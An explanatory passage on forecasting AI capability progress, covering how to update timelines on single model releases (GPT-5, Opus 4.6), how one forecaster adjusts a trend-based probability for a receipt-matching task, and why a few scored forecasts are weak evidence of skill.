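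ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had revised in the other direction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. When GPT-5 came in at a little over two, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past but not much faster. Six months later Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. Both forecasters were right to respond to new evidence, but the estimate for any single release is very uncertain, so a revision based on one should be small.

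Most of Ruth's questions have no published trend, but her own test can supply one. One question is about matching receipts to the bank statement by December 2027. If 40% of her failing tasks become solvable in each half-year, a task that fails now has a 64% chance of becoming solvable within two half-years. She lowers this to 55%, noting that the question requires nineteen correct attempts out of twenty, a stricter standard than her test uses. Her adjusted forecast will score 0.20 instead of 0.13 if the model succeeds, and 0.30 instead of 0.41 if it fails.

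Ruth can't judge from one such result whether her adjustment was wise, and even twenty results are weak evidence. If a forecaster says 70% on twenty independent questions, and 70% is the true probability for each, she still has about one chance in nine of scoring worse than someone who says 50% every time. Questions about AI are also rarely independent, since one strong model can settle several at once. A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, so the fairest comparison is with the score the trend alone would have earned on the same questions. If Ruth's adjustments have not beaten the figures she started from after a few years, she can use those figures without adjusting them.
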